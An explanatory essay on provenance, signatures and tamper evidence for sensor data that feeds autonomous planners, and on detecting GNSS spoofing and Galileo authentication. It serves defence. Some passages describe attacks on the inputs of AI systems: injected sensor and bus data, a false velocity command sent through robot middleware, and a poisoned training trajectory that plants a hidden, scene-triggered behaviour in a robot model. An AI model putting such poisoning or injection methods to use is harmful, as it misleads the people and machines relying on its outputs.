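# Provenance and tamper evidence for sensor data used by autonomous AI planners

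## The path from a physical event to an AI planner, and what "authentic" means along it

Provenance is the record of which device produced a piece of data, when, and what anyone has done to the data since. Tamper evidence means that someone can detect a change to data or to a device afterwards, even if nothing prevented it. Both apply to records of every kind, but they matter particularly for sensor data because autonomous machines act on measurements without a person looking at them first.

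A planner is the system that chooses actions from sensor data. In a self-driving car, software estimates where the car is, detects the objects around it and predicts how they will move, and the planner then selects a path and a speed. Drones and ships have similar systems. A software agent built on a language model is also a planner if, say, it reads a feed of tank levels and orders refills. The planner's only information about the road, the sea or the tank is the data it receives, so a false number that looks ordinary can produce a sensible plan for a situation that doesn't exist. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in robots and other physical AI systems, traces a case in which a false signal at the sensor becomes a ghost object in the output of the perception software, and the vehicle makes an emergency stop for it.

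A lidar, a sensor that comes up constantly in this field, fires short laser pulses and times the echoes. If an echo returns after *t* seconds, the object is at a distance *d* = *ct*/2, where *c* is the speed of light, so an object whose echo takes 200 nanoseconds is 30 metres away. Thousands of these measurements form a three-dimensional cloud of points, from which software infers cars, walls and people, but the lidar itself measures only the arrival time of light.

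A receiver for a global navigation satellite system (GNSS), such as GPS or Galileo, works from arrival times too. Each satellite broadcasts the time and its own position, and the receiver converts the delay of each signal into a distance. The receiver solves for four unknowns, its three coordinates and its clock error, so it needs at least four satellites. Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a microsecond, so an unnoticed delay of one microsecond in one signal adds about 300 metres to the distance calculated for that satellite.

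Whether data from such devices is "authentic" involves several questions, and the available remedies depend on where someone interferes along the path from the physical world to the planner.

### The route of one reading

In a hypothetical example, a software agent uses readings from a thermometer beside a runway to decide when to send out de-icing crews.

The path starts with the air around the probe, which anyone who gets close enough can warm or cool without access to a computer. The next stage is a sensing element, perhaps a resistor whose resistance varies with temperature, and a converter that turns the resulting voltage into a number. A person with a screwdriver can replace or recalibrate this hardware, a supplier can deliver a bad unit, and an outside signal can disturb it. It also goes wrong on its own. Feng and colleagues list calibration drift, thermal stress and component wear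 alongside deliberate attacks, and point out that such faults and attacks can leave a system in much the same corrupted state.

Firmware, the program stored on the device, then converts the raw number into degrees using calibration constants, and usually attaches a time. The manufacturer can change the firmware, and so can a technician, whoever controls the update channel, or an intruder who has found a flaw. One altered constant shifts every later reading by the same amount, and nothing later in the path looks odd.

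From there the number crosses a bus, a short set of shared wires between chips or between the units of a vehicle. Many buses do not verify who is sending. *SensorGuard-RV* (Noori and Shepherd, 2026) collects several published results about this stage. In one, ConfuSense, injected bus commands changed the operating modes and sampling rates of a drone's sensors, which disrupted the measurements available to the flight controller. In another, a flaw in Bosch's SensorAPI software let a malformed response from a counterfeit or compromised sensor corrupt measurement fields and memory in the device reading it. In both cases, the designers had assumed that the device at the other end of the wire would work as intended. The same assumption failed in higher-level software on Android phones, where the SMASheD project showed that malicious applications could inject sensor events that other applications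 accepted as real.

The runway station probably sends its readings to the agent through a gateway, an intermediate machine that joins two networks with different designs. Gateways have good reasons to round, average, convert units and discard duplicates, so a check that treats every alteration as an attack is hard to use there. The gateway's operator, or anyone who has broken into the machine, can also change a reading. The data then crosses the wider network, where a party on the path can read, alter, delay or drop unprotected messages. Robots contain a similar network, called middleware, which is software that passes messages between the robot's own programs. Feng and colleagues describe an unauthenticated program joining that traffic and issuing a false velocity command, which bypasses the planner, so the adversary doesn't need to deceive it.

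Finally, the reading is stored in a database or log, and the agent fetches it from there. Database administrators, the cloud provider and anybody with a stolen password can edit or delete entries long after the event. Stored data is also used to train models. Feng and colleagues describe a case in which somebody merges a falsified robot trajectory into a training set. The resulting model has a hidden behaviour that a particular scene later triggers, far from the original falsification in both time and place.

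Feng and colleagues divide this route into four layers: physical interaction, system and middleware, algorithm and decision, and cloud and data. They offer this as one useful scheme among several. Their more important observation seems to be that a failure rarely stays in the layer where it began, so a planner may first encounter a problem several stages after its cause. This also blurs the old engineering distinction between safety, which deals with random faults, and security, which deals with adversaries. An unlucky reflection and an attacker's laser pulse can produce the same phantom object in a lidar's output, and the car has to cope with either.

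### Spoofing, jamming, replay, relay and injection

In work on sensors, spoofing normally means feeding a sensor or receiver a counterfeit radio signal, light pulse or sound that it accepts as real. The word is used more broadly in computer security. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007), a reference for writers of internet standards, treats "spoofing attack" as a synonym for masquerade, in which one party poses as another.

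Jamming drowns out the true signal, so the sensor gets no usable reading. A jammed receiver typically reports that it has lost its fix, and the planner can slow down or switch to another source, whereas a spoofed receiver reports a false position with no sign of error. Shirey calls this second outcome "deception", in which an authorised party receives false data and believes it.

Replay and relay attacks involve no forgery. In a replay, the adversary records genuine data and sends it again later. In a relay, the adversary forwards genuine data from somewhere else with little delay. The data is unchanged from what the true source produced, but it arrives at a misleading time or place. For instance, a relayed satellite signal can carry genuine content and still arrive late enough to give a false position.

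Data injection means inserting false readings after the sensing element, whether in firmware, on a bus, on a network or in storage. The sensor itself may still be working correctly.

Warming the air around a thermometer does not fit neatly among these. The adversary forges no message and inserts no data, but changes the actual temperature, which the thermometer reports correctly. Some people would call the warm air a counterfeit signal, although the thermometer does not misidentify a source as a spoofed receiver does, because it only has to measure the temperature around it.

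### Hashes, tags, signatures and counters

A hash function takes data of any length and returns a short string of fixed length, often 256 bits. The same input always gives the same hash, and even a slight change to the input gives a completely different one. With a sound function, nobody can feasibly find a second input with the same hash, so comparing the hashes of two files is as good as comparing the files themselves. But computing a hash requires no secret, so an adversary who changes a reading can also replace its hash. The original hash helps only if it is stored where the adversary cannot change it.

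Older error checks such as the cyclic redundancy check look similar but do much less, because they were designed to catch accidental changes. Shirey gives the simplest example, a single parity bit for a whole message, which detects a change only if the number of altered bits is odd. That may be tolerable against noise, but it provides no protection against someone who can choose which bits to change.

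A message authentication code (MAC) adds a secret key *k*, shared by the sender and receiver. The sender computes a tag *t* = MAC(*k*, *m*) for the message *m*, and the receiver recomputes the tag and compares the two. Without the key, an adversary can do little better than guess, and a guess at a 128-bit tag succeeds with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, about 3 in 10³⁹. Because the receiver holds the same key, it can also create valid tags, so a MAC can assure the receiver that a message is authentic but can't settle a dispute between the receiver and the sender.

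Digital signatures remove that difficulty by using a pair of keys. The sender signs with a private key that it keeps secret, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. Under the definition used by NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, a third party can then confirm the integrity of the data and that it originated with whoever possesses the private key. Verification shows only that someone used the key, so if a thief has copied it out of the thermometer, the thief's signatures verify just as well.

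A public key is only a large number, so a receiver needs some reason to think it belongs to the runway station. A certificate provides that reason. It is a statement, signed by an authority, that ties the key to a name. The authority's own key may depend on another certificate, and so on up to a trust anchor, which is a key or organisation that the receiver accepts without further proof. Shirey notes that choosing an anchor is a matter of policy.

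Sequence numbers are the simplest of these tools. The station numbers each reading and signs the number along with the data. If readings 1041, 1042 and 1044 arrive, the receiver can detect that 1043 is missing, and if 1041 arrives again, the receiver can discard it. A counter shows the order of readings but not their age. It also doesn't reveal that the last reading is missing until the next one arrives, so the receiver can't distinguish a cut cable from a quiet sensor unless the sensor reports on a fixed schedule, even when it has nothing new to report.

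Age takes a little more care. Shirey describes a time stamp as evidence that data existed at or before a given moment. That helps someone who later needs to show that a photograph is old enough. A planner has the opposite worry, that the data is too old, and a time stamp added along the way doesn't help with it, since anyone can have a week-old reading stamped today. One remedy is a challenge. The receiver sends out a fresh, unpredictable number (a nonce) at time *t*₀, the sensor signs the nonce along with its reading, and the answer arrives at *t*₁. Nobody could have made that signature before the nonce existed, so

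*t*₀ ≤ time of signing ≤ *t*₁.

A fresh challenge bounds when the device signed a value, but not when it measured it. A device with faulty or altered firmware could answer the challenge by signing a stale value, and the receiver has to trust the device not to.

### Five properties, and five awkward cases

Official definitions are of limited help in separating the meanings of "authentic" because they disagree. NIST's *authenticity* entry gathers definitions from the institute's own publications. Some say that data came from its purported source, while others speak of being genuine, verifiable and trusted, which could cover nearly anything. NIST's *integrity* entry has more than twenty definitions. Most concern data that nobody has altered without authority, but one reads "complete and unaltered", which adds completeness. A cryptographer and a navigation engineer can also mean different things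 when they say a signal "has integrity", because in satellite navigation the word means the trust one can place in the *correctness* of position and time data, including the system's ability to warn users promptly when they should not rely on it.

Five separate properties avoid most of the confusion.

**Origin** means that the claimed device sent the data. NIST calls checking this *source authentication*. Shirey notes that data of any age can pass such a check.

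**Integrity**, in the narrow sense, means the data is unaltered. Origin depends on integrity because, as Shirey points out, nobody can verify the source of a message that has changed in transit.

**Freshness** means that the data is recent. Shirey's definition of "fresh" has two halves, recently generated and not replayed from an earlier exchange.

**Completeness** means that nothing is missing. The nearest standard idea is stream integrity, which protects a sequence of packets against insertion, reordering, deletion and delay. Shirey's glossary contrasts it with protecting each packet separately, which cannot detect a missing packet.

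**Truth** means that the data matches the world. Shirey calls this correctness integrity, but advises against using the term without a definition because it is neither well known nor precise. The glossary still distinguishes it clearly from two related terms. Data integrity concerns whether the values have stayed constant, and source integrity concerns how far one can rely on them, given who produced and handled them. Correctness integrity concerns the facts that the values are supposed to represent.

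The table applies the five properties to cases chosen to show how they differ. "Not shown" means the property may well hold, but the receiver has no evidence either way.

| Case | Origin | Integrity | Freshness | Completeness | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A signed thermometer held in ice | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, as a reading of the air |
| Yesterday's genuine video played today | Yes | Yes | No | Today's footage is missing | True of yesterday only |
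| A genuine image with the wrong date | Yes | Image yes, date no | Not shown | Yes | The scene is real, the date false |
| A log with its alarming entries removed | Yes | Each entry yes, the whole log no | Yes | No | Each entry true, the overall picture false |
| An unsigned reading that happens to be right | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Yes |

For the wrongly dated image, the answer depends on what the camera signed and when the error arose. Suppose the camera attached the correct date and somebody changed it later. If the camera signed the pixels and the date together, the change breaks the signature and the receiver can detect it. If it signed only the pixels, the image passes every check and misleads the receiver about when a bridge was standing or a field was flooded. The fault is then in the provenance record, which is itself data and needs the same protection as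 the image it describes. If the camera's clock was wrong from the start, a signature covering both the pixels and the date will still be valid, even though the date is false.

A log with deleted entries is the case most likely to mislead a careful engineer. Every remaining entry has a valid signature, so a program that checks them one by one finds no problem. Only something that links the entries to each other, such as a signed counter, exposes the gap. Without such a link, someone could delete the high readings from a pipe's pressure log, and a planner checking for rising pressure would see only accurate readings that look normal.

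Most sensors don't sign their readings, but most of those readings are presumably about right. A planner that discards every unsigned reading loses a lot of accurate information and may be less safe as a result.

### What a key can and cannot cover

Cryptography can secure origin, integrity, freshness and completeness only from the point where a device applies the key. For the runway thermometer, a signature added in the database protects the archive but none of the earlier steps. A signature added at the gateway also covers the network, and one added inside the station covers the gateway too, although the gateway must then pass on the original reading along with any average it computes from it. Even a design that starts very early leaves the steps before it unprotected. Noori and Shepherd protect readings from the controller that collects them to the processor, but they trust the sensor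 and its wiring and place manipulation of the measured quantity out of scope.

A signature alone establishes only the origin and integrity of sensor data. Freshness also requires a challenge or a trustworthy clock, and completeness requires counters. Even then, cryptography can reveal that data is missing but cannot recover it, so someone who cuts the link still deprives the planner of data.

A signature cannot show that a sensor reading is true, wherever the signing key is stored. The signature is computed on numbers, and an adversary who puts ice on a temperature sensor changes what it measures before there are any numbers to sign.

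A real instance appears to have occurred in Paris in April 2026. Users of the prediction market Polymarket could bet on the city's highest temperature for the day, and Euronews (2026) reported that Polymarket settled those bets using a single sensor near the edge of Charles de Gaulle airport, run by the French weather service, Météo-France. On 6 April that sensor's reading rose by 4°C in twelve minutes while other sources showed different figures. NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) dates a second spike to 15 April, while Euronews gives 19 April. One anonymous trader who staked $119 on that second day's temperature made $21,398. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that bettors put over twice as much money into each of the contracts in question as they usually staked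 on a day's temperature in Paris that month.

Météo-France filed a complaint and the police began to investigate. Reports from that time do not establish what happened. Rumours that somebody had heated the sensor were unverified, and interference with the electronics or the data would have produced the same curve. If the rumours were right, a signature on the readings would not have revealed the heating, because the right station would have signed a fresh, unaltered and complete series of measurements of air that somebody had warmed. Comparison with other stations exposed the spike. The analytics firm Bubblemaps found that no other weather station in the area had recorded it, and meteorologists ruled out a natural cause. NPR reported that Polymarket then moved its Paris bets to a device at Le Bourget airport. This changed the sensor it relied on but, as far as the report shows, did not add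 a second one.

People have bet on the weather for centuries, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes. A dishonest gambler could interfere with the thermometer, or leave it alone and bribe whoever keeps the record to change the figure. A signature made at the instrument would be a good defence against the bribery, since the changed figure would no longer match the signed one, but cryptography doesn't help against interference with the thermometer.

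### Tamper evidence and tamper resistance

Every cryptographic guarantee depends on the key, so the device that holds it needs physical protection. Tamper resistance makes interference harder, for example with a welded case or a chip whose circuits are buried in resin. Tamper evidence does not prevent interference but makes it visible afterward. Smith's encyclopedia entry *Tamper Evidence* (2011) describes it as design that aims to turn tampering into an irreversible physical change that a later audit can observe. The basic example is a seal that an intruder must break to get in, though Smith adds that people can often defeat such seals easily. Tamper detection means that the device itself detects the intrusion, and tamper response means that it then acts, for example by erasing its keys. Smith writes that the engineers who build these devices tend to regard "tamper-proof" as merely an aspiration.

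A similar division exists for data. Hashes, MACs and signatures are forms of tamper evidence, and none of them stops anyone from altering a stored reading. Shirey says that integrity services in general can detect and report a change, but that preventing one would require an error-free system to which no malicious user had access. A receiver can check a signature just before using a reading, whereas a broken seal reveals tampering only when someone inspects it. Later inspection may be enough for a court or an archive of satellite images, but it is no use to a car that has to decide within a second whether to brake.

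Physical evidence, like cryptographic evidence, does not reveal tampering that changes only the conditions around a sensor. Météo-France's technicians inspected both the Paris station and its data before the service complained to the police, according to Insurance Journal. But if someone only warmed the air beside the probe, the station's case would have stayed shut and any seal on it would have remained intact.

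## False satellite navigation signals in the field and how receivers detect them

A satellite navigation receiver measures whatever signals reach its antenna, so anyone nearby with a suitable transmitter can change what it receives without touching the receiver or its data.

### How a receiver finds its position and the time

Each satellite broadcasts a repeating code, a pattern of ones and zeros that looks random, along with a slower navigation message describing its orbit and clock. The receiver generates its own copy of the code and shifts it in time until it lines up with the incoming signal. The correlation, a measure of how well the two match, then rises to a sharp peak, and the shift at the peak gives the arrival time. Multiplying the apparent travel time by the speed of light gives a pseudorange, which is the distance to the satellite plus an error from the receiver's own clock. Leaving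 out smaller corrections, the pseudorange to satellite *i* is

*ρᵢ* = |**s***ᵢ* − **p**| + *cb*,

where **s***ᵢ* is the satellite's position, **p** the receiver's position, *c* the speed of light and *b* the amount by which the receiver's clock runs ahead. The same *b* appears in every equation, and solving for it is what requires a fourth satellite. A receiver can't work out where it is without also working out the time, and some users, such as mobile networks and power grids, mainly want the time.

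Kriezis, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing Monitoring Using Low-Cost COTS Receivers*, note that satellite navigation signals travel more than 20,000 km and arrive with less power than the receiver's thermal noise. The receiver can still find them because it knows their code in advance. Operators publish the civilian codes so that any manufacturer can build a receiver, which also lets anyone generate a signal with the right pattern. Received power falls with the square of distance, so a transmitter 20 km away, a thousand times closer than a satellite, needs roughly a millionth of the power to deliver an equally strong signal. Most civilian signals contain nothing that a receiver can use to verify their origin, although OSNMA now lets receivers authenticate Galileo's navigation data.

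Jamming and spoofing are distinct in principle, but one transmitter can have both effects. *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices* (Argo, Nardin and colleagues, 2026) classifies spoofing by the measurements the receiver ends up using. A false signal too weak to capture the receiver only adds noise, much as jamming does. If it captures the channels for only some satellites, the receiver combines inconsistent true and false measurements and may report a biased position or none. When every measurement is false, the receiver computes a wrong but internally consistent position. Relayed signals can have the same effect. *Jamming*, by the Norwegian defence research institute FFI, explains that such relaying, known as meaconing, can make every receiver in an area report the location of the relay's antenna.

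### Counting affected flights

Two aviation figures widely attributed to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, came from other organisations. EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* credited both to ICAO in November 2026.

*GPS Signal Interference Summary Report* (Faqir, 2025), a presentation to a regional ICAO meeting, counts 36,253 interference events from January 2023 to September 2024, or 0.77 per 1,000 flights. The figure comes from reports in the incident exchange of the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body. Of these reports, 25,756 were of jamming and 10,497 were of spoofing. Jamming reports rose by 58% and spoofing reports by 375%. The count leaves out events that crews didn't notice or report, and crews are more likely to miss spoofing because the receiver keeps showing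 a position. Some of the rise may reflect crews learning what to look for.

Faqir also gives figures from a second IATA programme, which collects data recorded automatically on aircraft. These data show 998,073 losses of GPS signal over the same months, or 79.85 per 1,000 flights, about a hundred times the rate of voluntary reports. The two programmes cover different flights, so the ratio is only a rough guide to under-reporting. Automatic recording can also miss spoofing, because a spoofed receiver need not lose its signal. IATA was still developing a measure for spoofing in February 2026, according to its *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026). The assessment puts signal losses at 39.9 per 1,000 flights for 2023 and 56.1 for 2024, well below Faqir's figure from the same programme, so the two evidently count differently. In the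 assessment's figures, the rate doubled from 28.1 in 2021 to 57.1 in 2025, though it hardly rose in the final year and the 2025 figure is provisional.

The second figure often credited to ICAO, 41,000 spoofed flights between 15 July and 15 August 2024, comes from OPSGROUP's *Report of the 2024 GPS Spoofing Workgroup* (2024). ICAO hosts a copy, but OPSGROUP, a community of people working in international flight operations, convened the workgroup and published its findings. Zurich University of Applied Sciences and the company SkAI Data Services supplied the estimate, using algorithms to search ADS-B messages, in which aircraft broadcast their positions, for flights reporting false locations. OPSGROUP warns that this method can't catch all spoofing and that the true number could be much higher. The analysts could assign only 17,000 of the flights to the region where the spoofing began, partly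 because jamming had already cut off the position of some aircraft, so a single flight can be both jammed and spoofed.

Later documents often merge jamming and spoofing. *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference* (2026), from the air traffic control association CANSO, cites the workgroup for a rise in "spoofing and jamming" from 300 incidents a day in January 2024 to more than 3,000 in August. The workgroup's key findings cover only spoofed flights and give a rise from 300 a day to 1,500. UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Interference in European Skies* (2025) opens with the growth of spoofing, then cites a report by six European states that "radio interference", which could be either, affected almost 123,000 flights. Aviación al Día's *2025 IATA Annual Safety Report* (2026) is more useful because it separates the two, giving a 67% rise in reported jamming since 2023 and a 193%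 rise in spoofing.

Jamming probably disrupted satellite navigation over the Netherlands on 9 November 2026. Dozens of aircraft lost accurate satellite navigation, and seven had trouble with it on approach to Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, according to a news report in RNTF's *Likely Russian Naval Jamming Hits Netherlands* (2026). All seven landed safely with help from controllers, who considered deliberate jamming plausible. RNTF, a foundation that campaigns for backups to satellite navigation, infers that Russian naval vessels in the North Sea caused the interference, but the controllers named no source.

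### Ships that jump together

Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026), in *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, searched for spoofing in the tracks of more than 367,000 ships from late November 2024 to early February 2025, using data from AIS, the system through which ships broadcast their positions. They predicted each ship's next position by assuming it kept its speed and heading. They flagged a reported position if it was more than 5 km from the prediction, implied a speed above 60 knots or put the ship on land. A suspected spoofing episode began when at least 70% of the positions in a half-hour window were flagged.

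They then looked for places where episodes on different ships coincided, because a strong false signal affects many ships in the area at once, while a faulty transponder or a captain who falsifies the ship's position affects only one. This left 31 persistent hot spots. Outside reports corroborate 13 of them, including the Black Sea and the Strait of Hormuz. Another nine, five of them in the North Sea and Baltic, are supported only by the pattern of movement. The widely quoted figure of 22 combines these two groups. The researchers call the remaining nine only suggestive.

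The result doesn't depend much on the 5 km limit, since all 31 hot spots remained at every value from 2 to 10 km. In 22 busy ports with no reported spoofing, the method typically flagged fewer than 0.1% of ships. But it can't find displacements below the limit, short episodes or spoofing of a single ship, so Raymaker and colleagues describe their count as a lower bound. The spoofing they counted was also fairly crude, and a ship's planner could reject most of the false positions with a simple speed check. Nobody knows how many subtler false positions the method missed.

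Independent data support some of the patterns. Ships off Gaza appeared to jump to Queen Alia airport in Jordan, and OPSGROUP had reported the same false location for aircraft in August 2024. The cause is less clear in the Gulf of Mexico, where nearly 200 ships appeared to jump simultaneously on 31 December 2024, either north–south or east–west. Raymaker and colleagues consider spoofing the most likely explanation. They also found the event in public US data, which makes a fault in their commercial data feed unlikely. However, a fault that corrupted latitude and longitude separately could produce similar jumps, and no outside report confirms the spoofing.

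The container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground in the Red Sea in May 2025 and remained there for more than five weeks. Reports attribute the accident to GPS spoofing, and before the grounding the ship's broadcast position had jumped onto a false straight line. Raymaker and colleagues found the same kind of line in their data from January, when the bulk carrier *Charmous* and at least 11 other ships jumped onto it near Port Sudan. The latitudes of the two lines matched to the fifth decimal place, or about one metre. This is strong evidence that the same source, or the same settings, remained in use for months. It doesn't show how the false position led to the grounding, which also depends on what the crew and the ship's systems relied on.

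Raymaker and colleagues exclude jamming because it causes gaps in a track, not coherent false tracks. That seems reasonable for a straight line tens of kilometres long, but isolated jumps are harder to interpret. *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026) describes a night in January 2026 when seven ships approaching Long Beach reported GPS outages. Tracks from at least seven vessels contained sudden jumps, one implying a speed above 100 knots, and another ship stopped broadcasting for nearly an hour. The coast guard identified a GPS test as the likely cause. Haley and Goward call the jumps consistent with spoofing, but badly degraded signals might also cause a receiver to produce some of them.

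### Jammertest

Records from ships and aircraft include the position a receiver calculated but not the signal it received. Jammertest, an annual exercise on the Norwegian island of Andøya, provides both. Seven Norwegian authorities and the company Testnor broadcast real interference on a known schedule while participants observe their own equipment. ESA's *Navigating through interference at Jammertest* reports that 360 people from 120 organisations attended in 2025. Mountains to the east contain the signals, and the open sea to the west leaves room for trials with ships.

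A helicopter trial that drew press coverage in September 2026 took place in 2024. According to TechSpot's *Norway spent 40 minutes convincing a helicopter's GPS it was flying into* (2026), a rescue helicopter and a small aircraft flew over Andøya while tracking screens showed tight turns and sharp patterns that neither had flown. Harald Hauglin of the Norwegian Metrology Service and his team let a false signal take over gradually, until a map display placed the test site in the Norwegian Sea. The headline wrongly attributes this false position to the helicopter. Equipment that detects spoofing by looking for a sudden jump would have had little to react to. FFI's *The invisible war* describes another helicopter at the event, a research aircraft of the Norwegian Air Ambulance Foundation, which carried instruments that recorded the effects of jamming for use in a tool to warn pilots.

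### Detecting a false signal without cryptography

A false signal usually has physical side effects that a receiver can look for even if its content is perfect. Argo and colleagues distinguish three levels of success: detecting that some signals are false, identifying which ones, and restoring a correct position. The checks below mostly reach the first or second level, so a planner that receives an alarm still needs another way to find its position.

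The simplest check uses the gain of the receiver's amplifier and *C*/*N*₀, the receiver's estimate of each satellite's signal strength relative to the noise. Satellite signals are weaker than the noise, so the gain normally depends on the noise alone and stays fairly steady. A nearby transmitter adds power, which lowers the gain. If *C*/*N*₀ also falls, the likely cause is jamming. If it rises for some satellites instead, those signals may be false. A drop in *C*/*N*₀ alone suggests that a building or a hill is in the way.

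Kriezis and colleagues made this idea more precise, using receivers that cost less than $400. Once jamming exceeds the normal noise, each extra decibel of received power lowers *C*/*N*₀ by about one decibel, so the sum of the two stays roughly constant. A false satellite signal that the receiver tracks can raise the sum. They set their detection thresholds to give about one false alarm per million seconds (12 days) and tested the method at Jammertest in 2024, where it detected interference more than 99% of the time.

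Identifying the type of interference was much harder. The spoofing trials used meaconing, and the method labelled it correctly only 53% to 67% of the time when it relied on a geostationary satellite, whose signal strength hardly varies. With ordinary GPS satellites, it was almost never right. In two of the seven tests, the receiver hadn't tracked any false signals, so there was nothing to classify. GPS signal strength also varies so much in normal use that a false signal has to be unusually strong to stand out. A planner may be able to tolerate a wrong label, since either label is a reason to stop trusting the position. A false signal close to normal strength is a bigger problem because it may not trigger an alarm.

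Signal quality monitoring examines the shape of the correlation peak. A clean signal gives a nearly symmetrical peak, and the receiver checks the symmetry using copies of the code that run slightly early and slightly late. When a genuine and a false signal overlap, their peaks merge into a distorted shape. The check can therefore detect a takeover in progress even if the total power looks normal. It is less useful once the false peak has moved away from the genuine one, and reflections from buildings distort the peak in a similar way. The check also requires access to the receiver's correlator outputs, which phone apps don't have.

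Genuine signals arrive from satellites spread across the sky, whereas false signals from a single transmitter all arrive from the same direction. A receiver with several antennas can measure that direction from small differences in the signal at each antenna. This method is hard to fool with one transmitter, whatever its signals contain, but it is less reliable against several transmitters in different places. It can also be expensive. Kriezis and colleagues describe a system of nine monitoring stations at Madrid airport, most with direction-finding antennas, that cost millions of euros. Because the stations stand along the perimeter, they may still miss a weak source inside the airport.

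Phones have no such antennas, but they can look for indirect signs that the signals share a source. Signals from one transmitter travel the same path to the phone, so a passing vehicle that weakens one of them weakens the rest too. Genuine signals travel different paths and fluctuate mostly independently. Several groups have therefore calculated the correlation between the *C*/*N*₀ values of each pair of satellites over a few seconds. Argo and colleagues consider this test more robust than using power and gain alone. It can also indicate which satellites are suspect, so the receiver can exclude them.

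A receiver can also check its clock error *b*, which should change smoothly at a rate that depends on the receiver's oscillator, so a sudden step is suspicious. At a navigation conference in Portland in 2017, someone failed to shut down a signal simulator properly, and phones within about 10 metres began to report the wrong date or time. A phone that compared the new date with its own clock could have rejected it. A slow change is harder to detect because it can look like the oscillator's normal drift, and the check is also weak if the false signals alter the position but not the time. Many receivers, including Android phones, can monitor their clock error, but the quality of the oscillator limits the result. At Jammertest, Hauglin's team had a much better reference, a clock linked by optical fibre to a receiver outside the affected area, and could follow the error in nanoseconds.

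False radio signals don't affect inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation. If the satellite position moves while the accelerometers register nothing, something is wrong. Argo and colleagues describe a study that combined satellite and inertial data in a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating motion from noisy measurements. The study monitored the innovation, which is the difference between each satellite measurement and the filter's prediction. On three phones, strong spoofing reliably pushed the innovation over the alarm limit. Reflections and weak signals also raised it, so false alarms were a problem.

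Comparing satellite positions with an inertial estimate works best over short periods. A constant accelerometer error *a* produces a position error of *at*²/2, so an error of 0.05 m/s² amounts to 2.5 metres after 10 seconds and 90 metres after a minute. A false position that moves away from the true one slowly enough can stay within that margin. Almost any phone, drone or car has the necessary sensors, and aircraft have far better ones. However, the inertial estimate has to remain independent of the satellite positions, and many systems continually use those positions to correct it. OPSGROUP lists hybrid inertial systems among the aircraft equipment that spoofing disrupted.

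### What the device exposes

An engineer's choice among these checks depends heavily on how much of the receiver's internal data is available. Until 2016 most phone apps could obtain only the final position. Android then began to expose raw measurements, including the gain, *C*/*N*₀ and pseudoranges. But after the same change in power, the reported gain goes up on some phones and down on others, so a limit that works on one model may fail on another. As far as Argo and colleagues know, no commercial phone gives access to correlator outputs or raw radio samples. Many don't pass on the navigation messages either, which would prevent an app from checking OSNMA itself.

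| Data available outside the receiver | Where it is available | Checks it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Final position and time | Nearly all phones | Comparison with inertial sensors or another clock |
| Gain, *C*/*N*₀, pseudoranges | Many Android phones | Power and gain, correlation between satellites, clock drift |
| Correlator outputs | Some dedicated receivers | Signal quality |
| Raw radio samples | Specialised receivers | Closer analysis of distortion, removal of interference |
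| Signals from several antennas | Airport monitors and other specialised equipment | Direction of arrival |

Phones sometimes resist spoofing without any deliberate check. In one study that Argo and colleagues review, three Android phones tracked the false signals but often left them out of the position calculation. The researchers suspected that genuine signals on a second frequency, together with Wi-Fi and mobile networks, had kept the phones' positions correct. When the same team tested 18 phones under harder conditions, many more reported the false location. Android has no built-in check that satellite signals are authentic. Unless the developer adds one, software that requests a phone's location receives a spoofed position in the same form as a real one.

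## Authenticating satellite navigation: the message, the range and the time

A receiver calculates its position from each satellite's navigation message and the signal's arrival time. An adversary can falsify either. OSNMA, Galileo's free authentication service, protects the message. Protection for arrival times is still being tested on open civilian signals. Both protections require the receiver to have the approximate time before it accepts anything from a satellite.

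### A chain of keys released in reverse

An ordinary message authentication code is poorly suited to a public broadcast because anyone who holds the key to check a tag can also forge one. Digital signatures avoid this problem but are long. Galileo had only 40 spare bits in every two seconds of its message, so a typical 512-bit signature would fill that space for almost 26 seconds. OSNMA therefore uses short tags for routine authentication and keeps each key secret until it is too late to forge tags with it, a method adapted from an existing protocol called TESLA.

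Before a chain of keys enters service, the operator chooses a random secret key *K_N* and hashes it again and again:

*Kᵢ* = Hash(*Kᵢ*₊₁).

The last result is the root key, *K*₀. The satellites then release the keys in the opposite order, starting with *K*₁. Anyone can hash *K*₅ to obtain *K*₄, but nobody can feasibly reverse the hash to work out *K*₆ from *K*₅. According to the European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Receiver Guidelines* (2024), the actual function hashes each key together with the Galileo time and a pattern specific to the chain, then shortens the result. This ties each key to one 30-second slot.

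Galileo signs the root key, *K*₀, to give the receiver a trustworthy starting point. The receiver checks that signature with Galileo's public key. When *K*₃ arrives, the receiver hashes it three times, and the result should be *K*₀. After that it can check *K*₄ against *K*₃ with a single hash. If the receiver misses *K*₄ in a tunnel, it can compute *K*₄ from *K*₅.

A receiver can get the public key from the internet or from the satellites. If the key comes from a satellite, the receiver checks it against its stored Merkle tree root, a single hash that summarises a set of public keys. The Galileo programme expects to replace this root very rarely, typically after more than ten years. A receiver must protect its stored material from alteration, but according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA)*, none of it has to be confidential.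 Taking a receiver apart therefore reveals no secret that would help to forge a signal.

Galileo sends its message in 30-second subframes. If one starts at time zero, the sequence for its data is as follows:

| Time | What the satellite sends |
|---|---|
| 0–30 s | The orbit and clock data |
| 30–60 s | The tag for that data |
| 60–90 s | The key that produced the tag |

The receiver stores the data and the tag, waits for the key, checks the key against the chain and then uses it to verify the tag. The tag also covers the satellite's identity and the time, so it can't be reused for another satellite or another time. The first result takes up to a minute and a half, but the three stages overlap, so new results can follow every 30 seconds. Only some of the satellites transmit OSNMA data at a time, but they also broadcast tags for the others.

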